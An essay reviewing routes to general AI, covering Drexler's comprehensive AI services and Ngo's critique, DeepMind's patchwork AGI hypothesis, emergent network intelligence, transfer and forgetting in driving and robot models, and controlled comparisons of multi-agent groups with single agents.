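In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he objected that making each service more powerful also makes it harder to make safe, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

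Combining weak services is hard because many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, to write his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which he had formed through conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. People also use the same faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar abilities, it would be more efficient to build those abilities once.

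Engineers could let training find the best way to divide a task, even if no one understands what each part does. But Ngo points out that by this standard each lobe of the human brain would be a service. A person would then be a collection of services, and the contrast between services and agents would disappear.

A new task also needs something to decide which services to use and in what order. Ngo expects this overseer to need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow a plan until it is complete. The system would then have a general agent at its centre, although it was supposed to work without one. The proposal to add modules to a driving system had the same problem with its supervisor.

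Shah, himself a critic of the model, suggested a way round this. Engineers could split the overseer into a planner, which thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and an executor, which reads the plan and carries out the next step. Each has a bounded job, but together they can pursue a task of any length. The planner would still need wide knowledge to work out in an hour how to cure a disease or open a factory. So the collection would probably have something general at its centre, most likely a general-purpose model, though not necessarily an agent that pursues its own goals over years.

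Economic pressure might turn such a system into an agent anyway. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues, partly on grounds of speed, against the idea that AI could remain a set of tools that give answers and leave people to act on them. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous speeds the process up by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trading decision, even instantaneous software can only double the speed, and a competitor without the supervisor will be faster. Something similar happened in chess matches where people teamed up with programs. At first the people chose most of the moves, and later they chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

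Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof: an agent can always give answers instead of acting, so it can match any tool, and it can do better where actions help.

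The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. It doesn't show which one a company with a fixed budget should train, and Gwern grants that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computing power. Early language models learned mostly without choosing actions, and developers later built agents on top of them. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training, which supports Gwern's argument.

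An agent need not be general, however. Gwern remarks that people who ask Google Maps for directions really want to arrive without having to drive. A self-driving car lets them do that, and it is an agent about as narrow as Google Maps. Drexler did not object to such agents and counted them among the services. So the pressure Gwern describes would take people out of the network and leave more of the decisions to software, but it wouldn't by itself merge the services into one system.

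Ngo describes how a company could come to merge separate AI systems. If one system gives the company strategic advice that its chief executive can't improve on, and another carries out that advice better than she could, the company no longer has a reason to employ her. Its owners might then connect the two systems directly and give them an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

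### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Language-model agents have led to a new version of the idea that a collection of systems could be generally intelligent together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that pass each piece of work to whichever member does it best, even though no member is an AGI. They call this a patchwork AGI and cite Drexler as a forerunner. Drexler's services come out of an organised development process, but a patchwork could form without a plan, as agents with different owners find one another and trade. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents rather than a single entity.

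Their main illustration is a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

The example makes the division of labour clear, but the limits on its members are somewhat artificial. B can search and D can run code because somebody gave them different tools. One good model with all the tools might well write the report by itself. Tomašev and colleagues better explain lasting differences between agents by pointing to scaffolding, the software around a model that guides how it works through a task. Scaffolding for tax law may make an agent better at tax law and worse at other things, so two agents with the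 same underlying model can have different skills.

Agents can pool their skills only if they can communicate. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies exchange tasks. An owner can publish a description of what an agent does, and other agents can then find that agent, send it jobs in a standard format and receive the results, without an engineer connecting them by hand. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these standards may increase general capability as much as improvements in the agents themselves. A self-driving car could join such a network, mainly to move things for the other agents, but it might not add much to their ability to reason.

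The economic case for specialists is that the best models cost too much for most jobs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 jobs a day. A top model can do all of them for $1 each, while specialists cost five cents a job but can do only 950 of them. Using the top model for everything costs $1,000, while using it only for the 50 hard jobs and specialists for the rest costs $97.50. The firm will choose the mixture, and it will want good software for deciding which job goes where. Tomašev and colleagues expect that even if top models become much cheaper, specialists may still cost slightly less.

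This is a good argument that specialists will do most jobs, but a much weaker one that they will reach general intelligence first. In the example, the specialists save money on the easy jobs, but the firm still needs the top model for the 50 jobs they can't do. For a patchwork AGI to come first, a group of specialists would have to succeed at a wide range of hard jobs that the best single model fails at. Only experiments can show whether groups outperform their members in this way.

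Tomašev and colleagues' account of coordination is also in tension with their emphasis on complementary skills. They point out that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, that one coordinator can deal with every member directly, and that many agents may be copies of a single base model, which makes them less likely to pursue conflicting aims. But copies of one model tend to know the same things and make the same mistakes, so each agent adds less to the group the more alike they are.

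A patchwork AGI could arrive gradually, as skills accumulate in the network, or suddenly, when someone introduces better software for distributing tasks. Better coordination could have a sudden effect because failures compound over many handovers. If a job requires 50 handovers between agents and each succeeds 90% of the time, the group will finish about one job in 200. If each succeeds 99% of the time, it will finish about 60% of them, although no agent has improved at its own work. Tomašev and colleagues also think that a patchwork might need no central coordinator, since agents could borrow or buy skills from one another directly.

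The timing also depends on how easily firms can adopt agents. When electricity and computers were new, firms had to reorganise before they saw much benefit, and measured productivity suffered for a while. The network will stay sparse if agents are just as difficult to introduce, but it could become dense very quickly if common standards remove most of the difficulty.

The definition is harder to apply when a network includes people. An ordinary company can already do anything its staff can do, so a network that hires people for any task that is difficult for its agents would be general in a trivial sense. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, but they would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow or physical tasks.

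### How anyone would recognise a patchwork AGI

A patchwork of agents has no release date, so it can't be tested before release as a single model can. Tomašev and colleagues propose judging the network by its collective abilities. They would count it as generally intelligent if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough cognitive domains. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for stable, dense clusters in the traffic between agents, which they call "intelligence cores". Because the change may be continuous, they would track how fast collective abilities grow as well as whether those abilities pass a threshold.

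Dense traffic seems the weakest of these signs. Two agents that keep returning the same file to each other for correction would also form a stable cluster with a lot of traffic. Comparing the group with its members is a better test, but only under equal conditions, because a group that uses 100 times as much computing power as one agent may perform better for that reason alone.

A network counts as a patchwork AGI only if it can solve problems that its best member can't. If one agent in the network becomes an AGI, the network may stop qualifying, even though it can still do everything it could before. A patchwork AGI can therefore exist only while no single model is general, and that period may be short, or already over if Brockman and Huang are right about current models.

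Individual models have improved since Tomašev and colleagues described their limits. They noted that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that it completes about half the time. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the testing organisation METR to measure reliably with its tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) explains that those tasks can't give reliable figures above 16 hours. Long software tasks are only one kind of cognitive work, but a patchwork now has less to add on them.

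A patchwork that became general would still have to become superintelligent. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. He thinks groups do best at problems that divide into parts members can solve and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain. A million agents might become superhuman at such work through numbers alone, but they would have less of an advantage on a problem that depends on one difficult idea.

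### Networks that nobody trains

Patchwork AGI starts from agents that are already fairly capable, but an older idea doesn't require them. In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He didn't explain in detail how this would happen.

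The phrase "wake up" conflates intelligence, which is about what a system can do, with consciousness, which is about whether it experiences anything. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence deliberately leaves consciousness open. On some theories, a system could have either one without the other. One such theory is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how much a system as a whole does beyond what its parts would do separately. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated that, by this measure, a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, although it would do nothing clever. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. If he is right, the internet could be conscious without being intelligent, so finding that a network was conscious would not help us judge whether it was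 becoming superintelligent.

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, has developed the idea of an intelligent network further than Vinge did. His "global brain" consists of all the people on Earth and the technology that connects them, and he thinks it already has some intelligence and is gaining more. In the 1990s he and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed that the web could learn by strengthening the links people use most, much as a brain strengthens active connections. They built a web of 150 common English nouns and asked people to click from each word to the one that seemed most related. Each click strengthened the chosen link, and could also strengthen the reverse link and create shortcuts past intermediate words. Related words gradually became closely linked.

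Heylighen and Bollen's network did learn, but they designed its learning rule, and its knowledge came from the people who clicked. Anyone who thinks intelligence could emerge spontaneously has to explain where it would come from if nobody designed such a rule.

Having many connections isn't enough to make a network intelligent, though people sometimes compare the number in the internet with the number in a human brain. A language model has exactly as many weights before training, when it produces gibberish, as it has afterwards. The only difference is that training has found good values for those weights. Natural selection did something similar for brains. A network that nobody trains would need a substitute for these processes. Its parts or connections would have to vary, and something would have to favour the variations that made the network better at solving problems.

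Markets are probably the best candidate for a selection process that could make a network of services more intelligent. Useful services earn money and spread, while useless ones tend to disappear. Drexler calls the global economy a diffuse intelligent system that tends to acquire resources and improve its technology because its members have local reasons to do so. He warns against mistaking these tendencies for the will of a single agent. But customers reward a service for being useful to them, not for making the whole network more intelligent. There is also only one internet, so better and worse versions of it can't compete. Selection among the parts can still improve the whole, as it often has in the economy, but it can equally favour profitable spam. Programs that copy themselves, such as computer viruses, would also face selection, but mainly for spreading, and a program can spread very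 well without being able to do anything else.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses Vinge's suggestion but relies on engineers instead of selection. He considers the objection that intelligence is hard enough to build on purpose and so is very unlikely to appear by accident. He finds it more plausible that many people spend years improving the internet's search algorithms, data formats, software agents and protocols, until it lacks only one ingredient of superintelligence, which somebody then adds. He recognises that this merges into the ordinary path of building artificial general intelligence. It would no longer be spontaneous emergence, since people would have designed most of what made the network intelligent.

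Connecting cars would achieve very little by itself. Suppose a million cars warn each other about ice and sudden braking. Patterns will appear that no engineer intended, just as human drivers' small reactions to one another can cause a traffic jam on a road with no accident or bottleneck. The jam is emergent, but it doesn't solve any problem. Nothing adjusts how the cars communicate based on how well they do as a group. The manufacturer could use the warnings in fleet learning, but that would only make the cars better at driving.

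A network of language-model agents has a much better starting point, because training has already given its members broad abilities and the network only has to organise them. It might also provide a crude kind of selection. If agents record their methods in a shared store and other agents copy those that seem to have worked, successful methods could spread and improve without anyone retraining a model. Human cultures have accumulated knowledge in a similar way. How much the methods improved would depend on how well agents could tell those that work from those that only appear to, since mistakes could spread just as easily.

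## Experiments on transfer from one task to others

Agents in a network can copy one another's methods only if they are capable enough to use them, and today's models get that capability from training. The arguments about a single car and about networks therefore both depend on transfer, meaning ability at one task gained from training on another. Driving could produce a general system only if training on it greatly improved ability at work unrelated to roads.

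More experiments have tested whether general knowledge improves a system's driving than whether learning to drive improves its performance on unrelated tasks, such as legal work. This is because carmakers have a good reason to study the first question and much less reason to study the second.

### Several driving tasks in one model

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, trained a small version of Gemini further on driving. The resulting model, also called EMMA, receives pictures from cameras around the car, along with text giving an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions. It answers in text, so a planned path is a list of coordinates written in ordinary digits. The researchers can switch it to a different task by changing the question. If they ask it to detect every object, it lists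 the position and size of each one.

This made it easy to test for transfer. The researchers trained some versions on a single task and others on two or three, and compared them. The table gives each version's improvement over a model trained on that task alone, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Tasks trained together | Planning a path | Detecting objects | Mapping lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
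| Detecting and mapping | – | +1.6% (±1.0) | +2.4% (±0.8) |
| Planning and detecting | +1.4% (±2.8) | +5.6% (±1.1) | – |
| Planning and mapping | −1.4% (±2.9) | – | +3.5% (±0.9) |
| All three | +1.4% (±2.8) | +5.5% (±1.1) | +2.4% (±0.8) |

Object detection clearly benefited, and it gained most from being trained together with planning. That makes sense, because a model has to detect the cars in its way to predict a good path. Hwang and colleagues conclude that joint training improved all three tasks, but their figures support this for only two. The gain in planning is half its standard deviation, so it could easily be chance.

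Transfer also depended on the order of training. In another experiment, the researchers taught EMMA to recognise when roadworks or an emergency had temporarily blocked the road. Training it on lane mapping at the same time didn't help, but its performance improved when they first trained it on lane mapping alone for a long period and then on both tasks together.

Hwang and colleagues call the multi-task version a "generalist", meaning that it does many driving tasks. These tasks all use the same street images, so they are about as closely related as separate tasks can be.

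### What general training does for driving

Gemini's original training had much less to do with driving, and EMMA gives some evidence of how much it helped. On nuScenes, a public dataset, the researchers trained one version from Gemini's weights and another from random weights, which contain no knowledge. When predicting the car's path over the next three seconds, the version that started from random weights had an average error of 37 centimetres, compared with 32 for the one that started from Gemini's. A third version, which had also been trained on Waymo's much larger private collection of drives, had an average error of 29 centimetres.

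General pretraining did transfer to driving, but the gain was modest, and there are two reasons not to give its size much weight. The training set contained only about six hours of driving, and a network that starts from random weights might catch up with more data. The test is also quite easy, because over three seconds most cars carry on as they were. A simple network called Ego-MLP, which relies on the car's own recent motion, had an average error of 35 centimetres, slightly better than EMMA when it started from random weights.

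EMMA also planned better when it wrote out its reasons before choosing a path, by up to 6.7% on Waymo's private data. Naming the critical objects on the road improved planning by 1.5%, and stating a general decision, such as keeping a low speed, improved it by 3%. Describing the weather, time of day and type of road made no difference. This fits the argument that driving rewards only the knowledge that changes the path.

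*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), by the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a driving model built on Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model that takes both images and text. The developers replaced the image-processing part of two existing object detectors with the one from Qwen3.5-4B. On a scale of 0 to 100, one detector's precision rose from 33.0 to 40.8 and the other's from 29.8 to 37.6. However, the new part also has a different design from the old one, so its general training may not explain all of the improvement.

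General training also left Qwen3.5-4B with a lot to learn from driving data. It could describe a street quite well but had not learned to measure one accurately. When the developers froze the model and trained only a new module to read three-dimensional positions from it, precision was 33.5. When they also trained the model itself on the driving data, precision reached 44.0.

Planning depended less on this extra training. The developers trained one planner on top of the original Qwen3.5-4B and another on top of the version trained on driving. On a test that scores paths by human ratings, the first planner got 7.88, the second got 7.96, and human drivers got 8.13. A planner could apparently get most of what it needed from a model that hadn't been adapted to driving. But the developers didn't train a planner without a general-purpose model underneath, so we can't tell from these scores how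 much the general training contributed.

Evidence about earlier training on video is weaker still. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* also tests DriveWAM and SimWAM, two driving models trained partly to generate what would happen next. Their average errors over three seconds were 69 and 43 centimetres, compared with 42 for Qwen-Drive. The models differ in size, data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to predict the future. Isolating it would require comparing two copies of the same model, only one of which had that training.

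### How driving error falls with computing power

Language models could do a wider range of tasks as developers trained larger ones on more data, and driving models may follow the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on data drawn from 447,000 hours of human driving. Each model received five seconds of history, including the positions of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

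The error fell in a regular way as computing power increased. The researchers fitted it with the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *L*<sub>∞</sub>

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *L* is the error. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. The last term is a floor that more computing power can't lower. In words, each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the error above the floor.

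Suppose the floor is 1.0, a small model's error is 1.8, and each tenfold increase halves the part above the floor. The error then falls to 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. The first tenfold increase removes 0.4 and the third only 0.1, although the third is 100 times as large. These numbers are invented, but the fitted curve has this shape.

The researchers also estimated how the size of the model and its training data should grow with computing power, *C*. In their fit, the ideal number of weights grows as *C*<sup>0.63</sup> and the ideal number of training examples as *C*<sup>0.44</sup>. Ten times the computing power therefore calls for about 4.3 times as many weights (10<sup>0.63</sup>) and 2.75 times as many examples (10<sup>0.44</sup>). If the best model for some amount of computing power had 10 million weights and learned from 200 million examples, the best model for ten times as much would have about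 43 million weights and need about 550 million examples, slightly more than the 541 million in the whole dataset.

Models with lower prediction error also drove better in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the models to follow a route and ran them through 30-second scenarios. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Models trained with more compute failed less often. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a summary for the public, claims that developers can now "begin to know with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance. But Baniodeh and colleagues write that their range of training compute is too narrow to establish a law for driving performance, and that the floor in their results might come from their limited data or simplified inputs.

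These results don't measure generality. Part of the floor on prediction error probably exists because nobody can be certain whether the driver ahead will turn left. A model that reached that floor would forecast movement on roads almost perfectly, but it would still be narrow.

General knowledge may be less useful for driving than for text. With the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving needs less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning, though they note that most of their data shows uneventful driving, such as going straight. The driving models' inputs may also have contributed to the difference. They did not include shop signs or pedestrians' faces, so the models had few chances to use knowledge of the wider world.

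The study did find useful transfer within traffic. The researchers trained models to predict the behavior of other road users but not of Waymo's own car, and the models then predicted that car's behavior reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of recorded driving by Waymo's own drivers. A company could therefore learn from vehicles it doesn't own, although all the observations in this experiment came from Waymo's sensors.

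### Whether driving improves anything else

In the most important experiment for generalisation, researchers would do the reverse and train a network on driving, then test it on an unrelated task. None of these driving studies does this with a network trained only on driving. Hwang and colleagues had a suitable network, a version of EMMA that started from random weights, but they used it only as a baseline for path planning.

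*Qwen-Drive-1.0* comes closest to testing whether learning to drive changes a model's general abilities. It reports Qwen3.5-4B's scores on 15 general tests before and after training on driving. The average fell from 67.4 to 66.4 on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and recognition, and rose from 53.0 to 54.0 on five tests of spatial understanding and locating objects. Results on individual tests varied more than these averages suggest.

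| Test | Before driving | After driving | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in varied pictures | 40.8 | 45.9 | +5.1 |
| Spatial relations between objects | 76.0 | 78.9 | +2.9 |
| Questions about real-world photographs | 76.3 | 79.0 | +2.6 |
| Spatial reasoning for robots | 46.3 | 48.5 | +2.3 |
| Reading scientific charts | 65.1 | 64.4 | −0.7 |
| Questions about three-dimensional scenes | 47.4 | 45.8 | −1.6 |
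| Advanced questions in academic subjects | 64.9 | 62.7 | −2.1 |
| Locating a place from a description | 54.5 | 50.8 | −3.7 |
| Counting objects | 35.9 | 31.7 | −4.1 |

The improvements are mostly in finding things and judging where they are, which drivers do all the time. There is no sign of a benefit for academic subjects. This is roughly what we would expect if driving taught skills close to driving, though performance on two of the spatial tests got worse.

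Even the improvements may not have come from driving. About 31% of the training material was general pictures and text, which the developers included to preserve the model's other skills. This material could also have taught the model to find objects. The developers compared three training mixtures, but none contained the same general material without driving data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

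One of the developers' comparisons hints that the most specialised training helped least with other tasks. After the model was trained on questions and answers about driving, mixed with the general material, its average on all 15 tests rose from 62.6 to 63.2. When the developers added training in three-dimensional perception of roads, the average was 62.3. These differences may be too small to mean anything.

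### Forgetting

Specialised training without general material can seriously damage a model's other abilities. *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a smaller Qwen model correctly answered 29.2% of a set of questions about traffic scenes before it learned to drive, 11.1% after training on one driving dataset, and 7.0% after training on two.

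The researchers then made traffic questions about 10% of the training examples, and accuracy rose to 60.2%. They acknowledge that practice with this question format would be expected to raise the score. Planning also improved. The error at the end of the predicted path had risen from 5.95 to 6.02 when they added the second driving dataset, and it fell to 5.85 when they added the questions. Keeping the model's language skills may therefore have helped it drive, although the difference is small.

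Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, studied forgetting in rare situations. From about 200,000 road scenes they selected 1,000 that contained unusual things, such as geese or a ship, and asked models to name the noteworthy objects. A language model graded the answers, giving full credit for clearly noticing an object and half credit for a vague mention. The driving model RecogDrive scored 41.3, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 55.2. The driving models that the researchers could compare with their originals kept between about 30% and 74% of the original score.

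A driver needs to recognise the forgotten objects, since a car that fails to notice a rock in the road may hit it. But they were also rare, and if the argument from the training signal is right, training will do little to preserve the skill of noticing rare objects.

Mao and colleagues also compared ways of limiting the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, lowered one model's score for noticing objects from 36.8 to 23.6. A popular alternative called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. It did almost no better, at 23.8, and made the model worse at answering traffic questions. The researchers' own method also freezes the original weights, but chooses among several small added modules according to the scene. It raised the score to 29.0, still well below the original 36.8.

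### Robots

Robotics researchers have tried to build general systems from physical tasks for longer, and with more variety. In 2022 DeepMind's "A Generalist Agent" introduced Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. Gato showed that one set of weights can hold many skills, but its developers had trained it on examples of all of them. When they left an Atari boxing game out of the training and taught it to Gato later, the earlier training didn't help. They suspected that the game looked too different from everything else in the training data.

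The Open X-Embodiment project of 2023 tested transfer between robots more directly. Its members pooled over a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had been using. Training on the pooled data also made a larger model, which had learned from text and images on the web, about three times as successful at skills that appeared only in another robot's data. These results show transfer to a different body, but most of the robots were arms moving household objects, and the tests involved similar tasks.

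Many newer robot models start from a general-purpose model, as EMMA does, and have the same problem with forgetting. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL only on robot movements lowered its score on the POPE test from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE measures whether a model can tell if a particular object appears in a picture.

A model that guessed would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it had learned to respond to every picture with a movement. It may still have been able to recognise the objects, but *TwinBrainVLA* interprets the collapse as the loss of the features needed to understand images. One could check which explanation is right by retraining the model on a few dozen questions and seeing how quickly its score recovered.

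Researchers disagree about whether mixing in general material solves the problem. *Actions as Language* (2025) calls this the most common effective remedy, although finding the right proportion takes many training runs. In *TwinBrainVLA*, training on equal parts robot data and general questions did not prevent the decline. Qwen-Drive used a smaller share of general material but lost only about one point on its tests of general knowledge.

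How the developers divided Qwen-Drive may explain some of this difference. A separate network with about 1.1 billion weights produces the car's path, and the developers froze the general-purpose model while training that network. The general-purpose model learned about driving mainly through questions and answers in language, which resembled its earlier training. *Actions as Language* applies a similar idea to robots by expressing their movements in words.

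Qwen-Drive's developers had a commercial reason to preserve its general skills. Carmakers are starting to run the driving system and the car's voice assistant on the same computer, and using one model for both saves money. A future car may therefore be able to discuss philosophy, but these experiments suggest that its developers will have to prevent training on driving data from weakening that ability.

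### Good driving without general ability

One model can drive better than another yet score far lower on tests of general ability. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* compares its model with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia. On the ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and recognition, Alpamayo averaged 14.7 and Qwen-Drive 66.4. But Alpamayo drove better by several measures. It predicted paths more accurately and, in simulation, travelled further per at-fault incident, although it left the road more often.

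Some of Alpamayo's low scores may reflect trouble with the format of the questions. The comparison also doesn't show that forgetting makes a model drive better, because Alpamayo had about twice as many weights as Qwen-Drive and far more driving data. Still, a model can drive well and do very badly on general tests, so driving error would rank these two models in the wrong order as a measure of progress towards general intelligence.

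Transfer can be unreliable even between cars. The Qwen-Drive team trained a detector on nuScenes, whose cars have six cameras, and tested it on a dataset whose cars have eight. Its score fell from 34.1 to 16.5. Training on both datasets recovered most of the loss but made the detector worse at some tasks on the original cars, partly because the two datasets label the same things differently. Since a change of cameras and labels can halve a driving model's score, success at one driving task is very weak evidence of success at tasks that don't involve driving.

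A fair comparison between a driving network and a text network would also need an untrained network of the same size. A network that has only learned to drive can't answer written questions, so researchers would have to train all three briefly on the same unrelated subject, such as algebra, and measure how quickly each one learned. If the driving network learned algebra much faster than the untrained one, that would be evidence that driving can lead to general ability.

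## Experiments on groups of AI agents

The combination route depends on groups solving problems that their best member can't, even when that member gets as much computing power as the whole group. Five agents working for a minute each use about as much computing power as one agent working for five minutes, so in a fair test the single agent gets either five minutes or five one-minute attempts.

Many published comparisons between a group of agents and a single agent give the single agent only one attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the group's lead disappeared when the model could answer several times and submit its most common answer.

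### Chains and votes

Dividing a job among specialist agents helps if it makes each step more reliable, but every handover between them is another chance to fail. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes occur independently. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of its jobs (0.95<sup>20</sup>), while one that is 99% reliable will finish about 82%. If 20 specialists and the 19 handovers between them are each 99% reliable, the group will finish only about 68%.

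Checking can make up for a lot of this. If a checker finds and corrects half the mistakes of the agent that is 95% reliable, the agent's success rate rises from 36% to about 60%. A single agent can also check its own work, though it may overlook the same mistake twice.

Voting works differently because the agents all attempt the same problem. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. If they always err together, as copies of one model may, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most agents get wrong. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

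Copies of real models fall between these extremes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi summarises an experiment on 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a vote over five answers was right 74.7%. If errors had been independent and the questions equally hard, the vote would have reached almost 80%. After the five agents read and debated one another's answers, their accuracy was 71.5%, which was better than a single answer but worse than a vote on their answers from before the debate.

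### Where groups gain and where they lose

The broadest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task that require many actions, and compared a single agent with four group designs. In one design, agents worked independently and a program simply joined their answers together. In the other three, agents worked under a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. All the designs had the same tools and instructions.

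The table shows a single agent's success rate and how far the best and worst group designs scored above or below it, as a percentage of that rate.

| Task | One agent | Best group design | Worst group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
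| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%.

Groups did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily into separate tasks. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. Tomašev and colleagues used a very similar example to illustrate a patchwork AGI. The group's success rate of 63.1% is the best evidence in these experiments for the combination route.

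The steps in each Minecraft task had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a group with a coordinator, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, and the other two jobs used up effort that the group needed for planning.

Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning across the designs, at an average of 4,800 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. But they also report that single agents succeeded about five times as often per token as groups that combined a coordinator with debate. The groups probably used extra tokens that the matching left out, perhaps to read messages. If so, the comparison favored the groups, which makes their losses more convincing and their gain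 in financial analysis less so.

Groups tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of a model and a task set (software or command-line), though each combination used only 20 tasks, so the individual scores are very uncertain. On the office tasks, however, one group design did better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. If the rule is roughly right, groups will be worth using on fewer of today's tasks as models improve, although people will also start giving agents harder ones.

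### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the amount of thinking more tightly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave four models questions that require linking several facts, such as finding the birthplace of a film director's spouse. A single agent could use the whole budget of thinking tokens, while each of five group designs had to divide the same budget among its members.

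| Thinking tokens | One agent | Best group design on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Groups did better only at the smallest token budget, which Tran and Kiela consider too small for useful reasoning. With 10,000 tokens, there was almost no difference.

The researchers explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If one agent reads a document and sends a summary to another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the document did. An ideal reader with the whole document will therefore do at least as well as one with only the summary. Real models overlook things in long or messy documents, so a group might still do better by filtering the material first. To test this, they replaced some of the tokens in the material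 with random ones. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens, but a group working in sequence did better at 70%.

The sequential group also solved some questions that the single agent missed. With one version of Gemini and a budget of 1,000 tokens, only the group was right on 72 of 1,175 questions, while only the single agent was right on 124. The single agent might have solved some of those 72 on a second attempt.

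Two other studies suggest that the benefit of a group depends on the model and is often small. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with separate roles scored 1.5 percentage points higher than a single agent, a difference well within the range of chance. When the team was given two to three times as much computing power, both scored 73.9%. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents on writing programs and proving that they work. Dividing the job into smaller goals for several agents helped Gemini 3 considerably, but GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better working through it in sequence.

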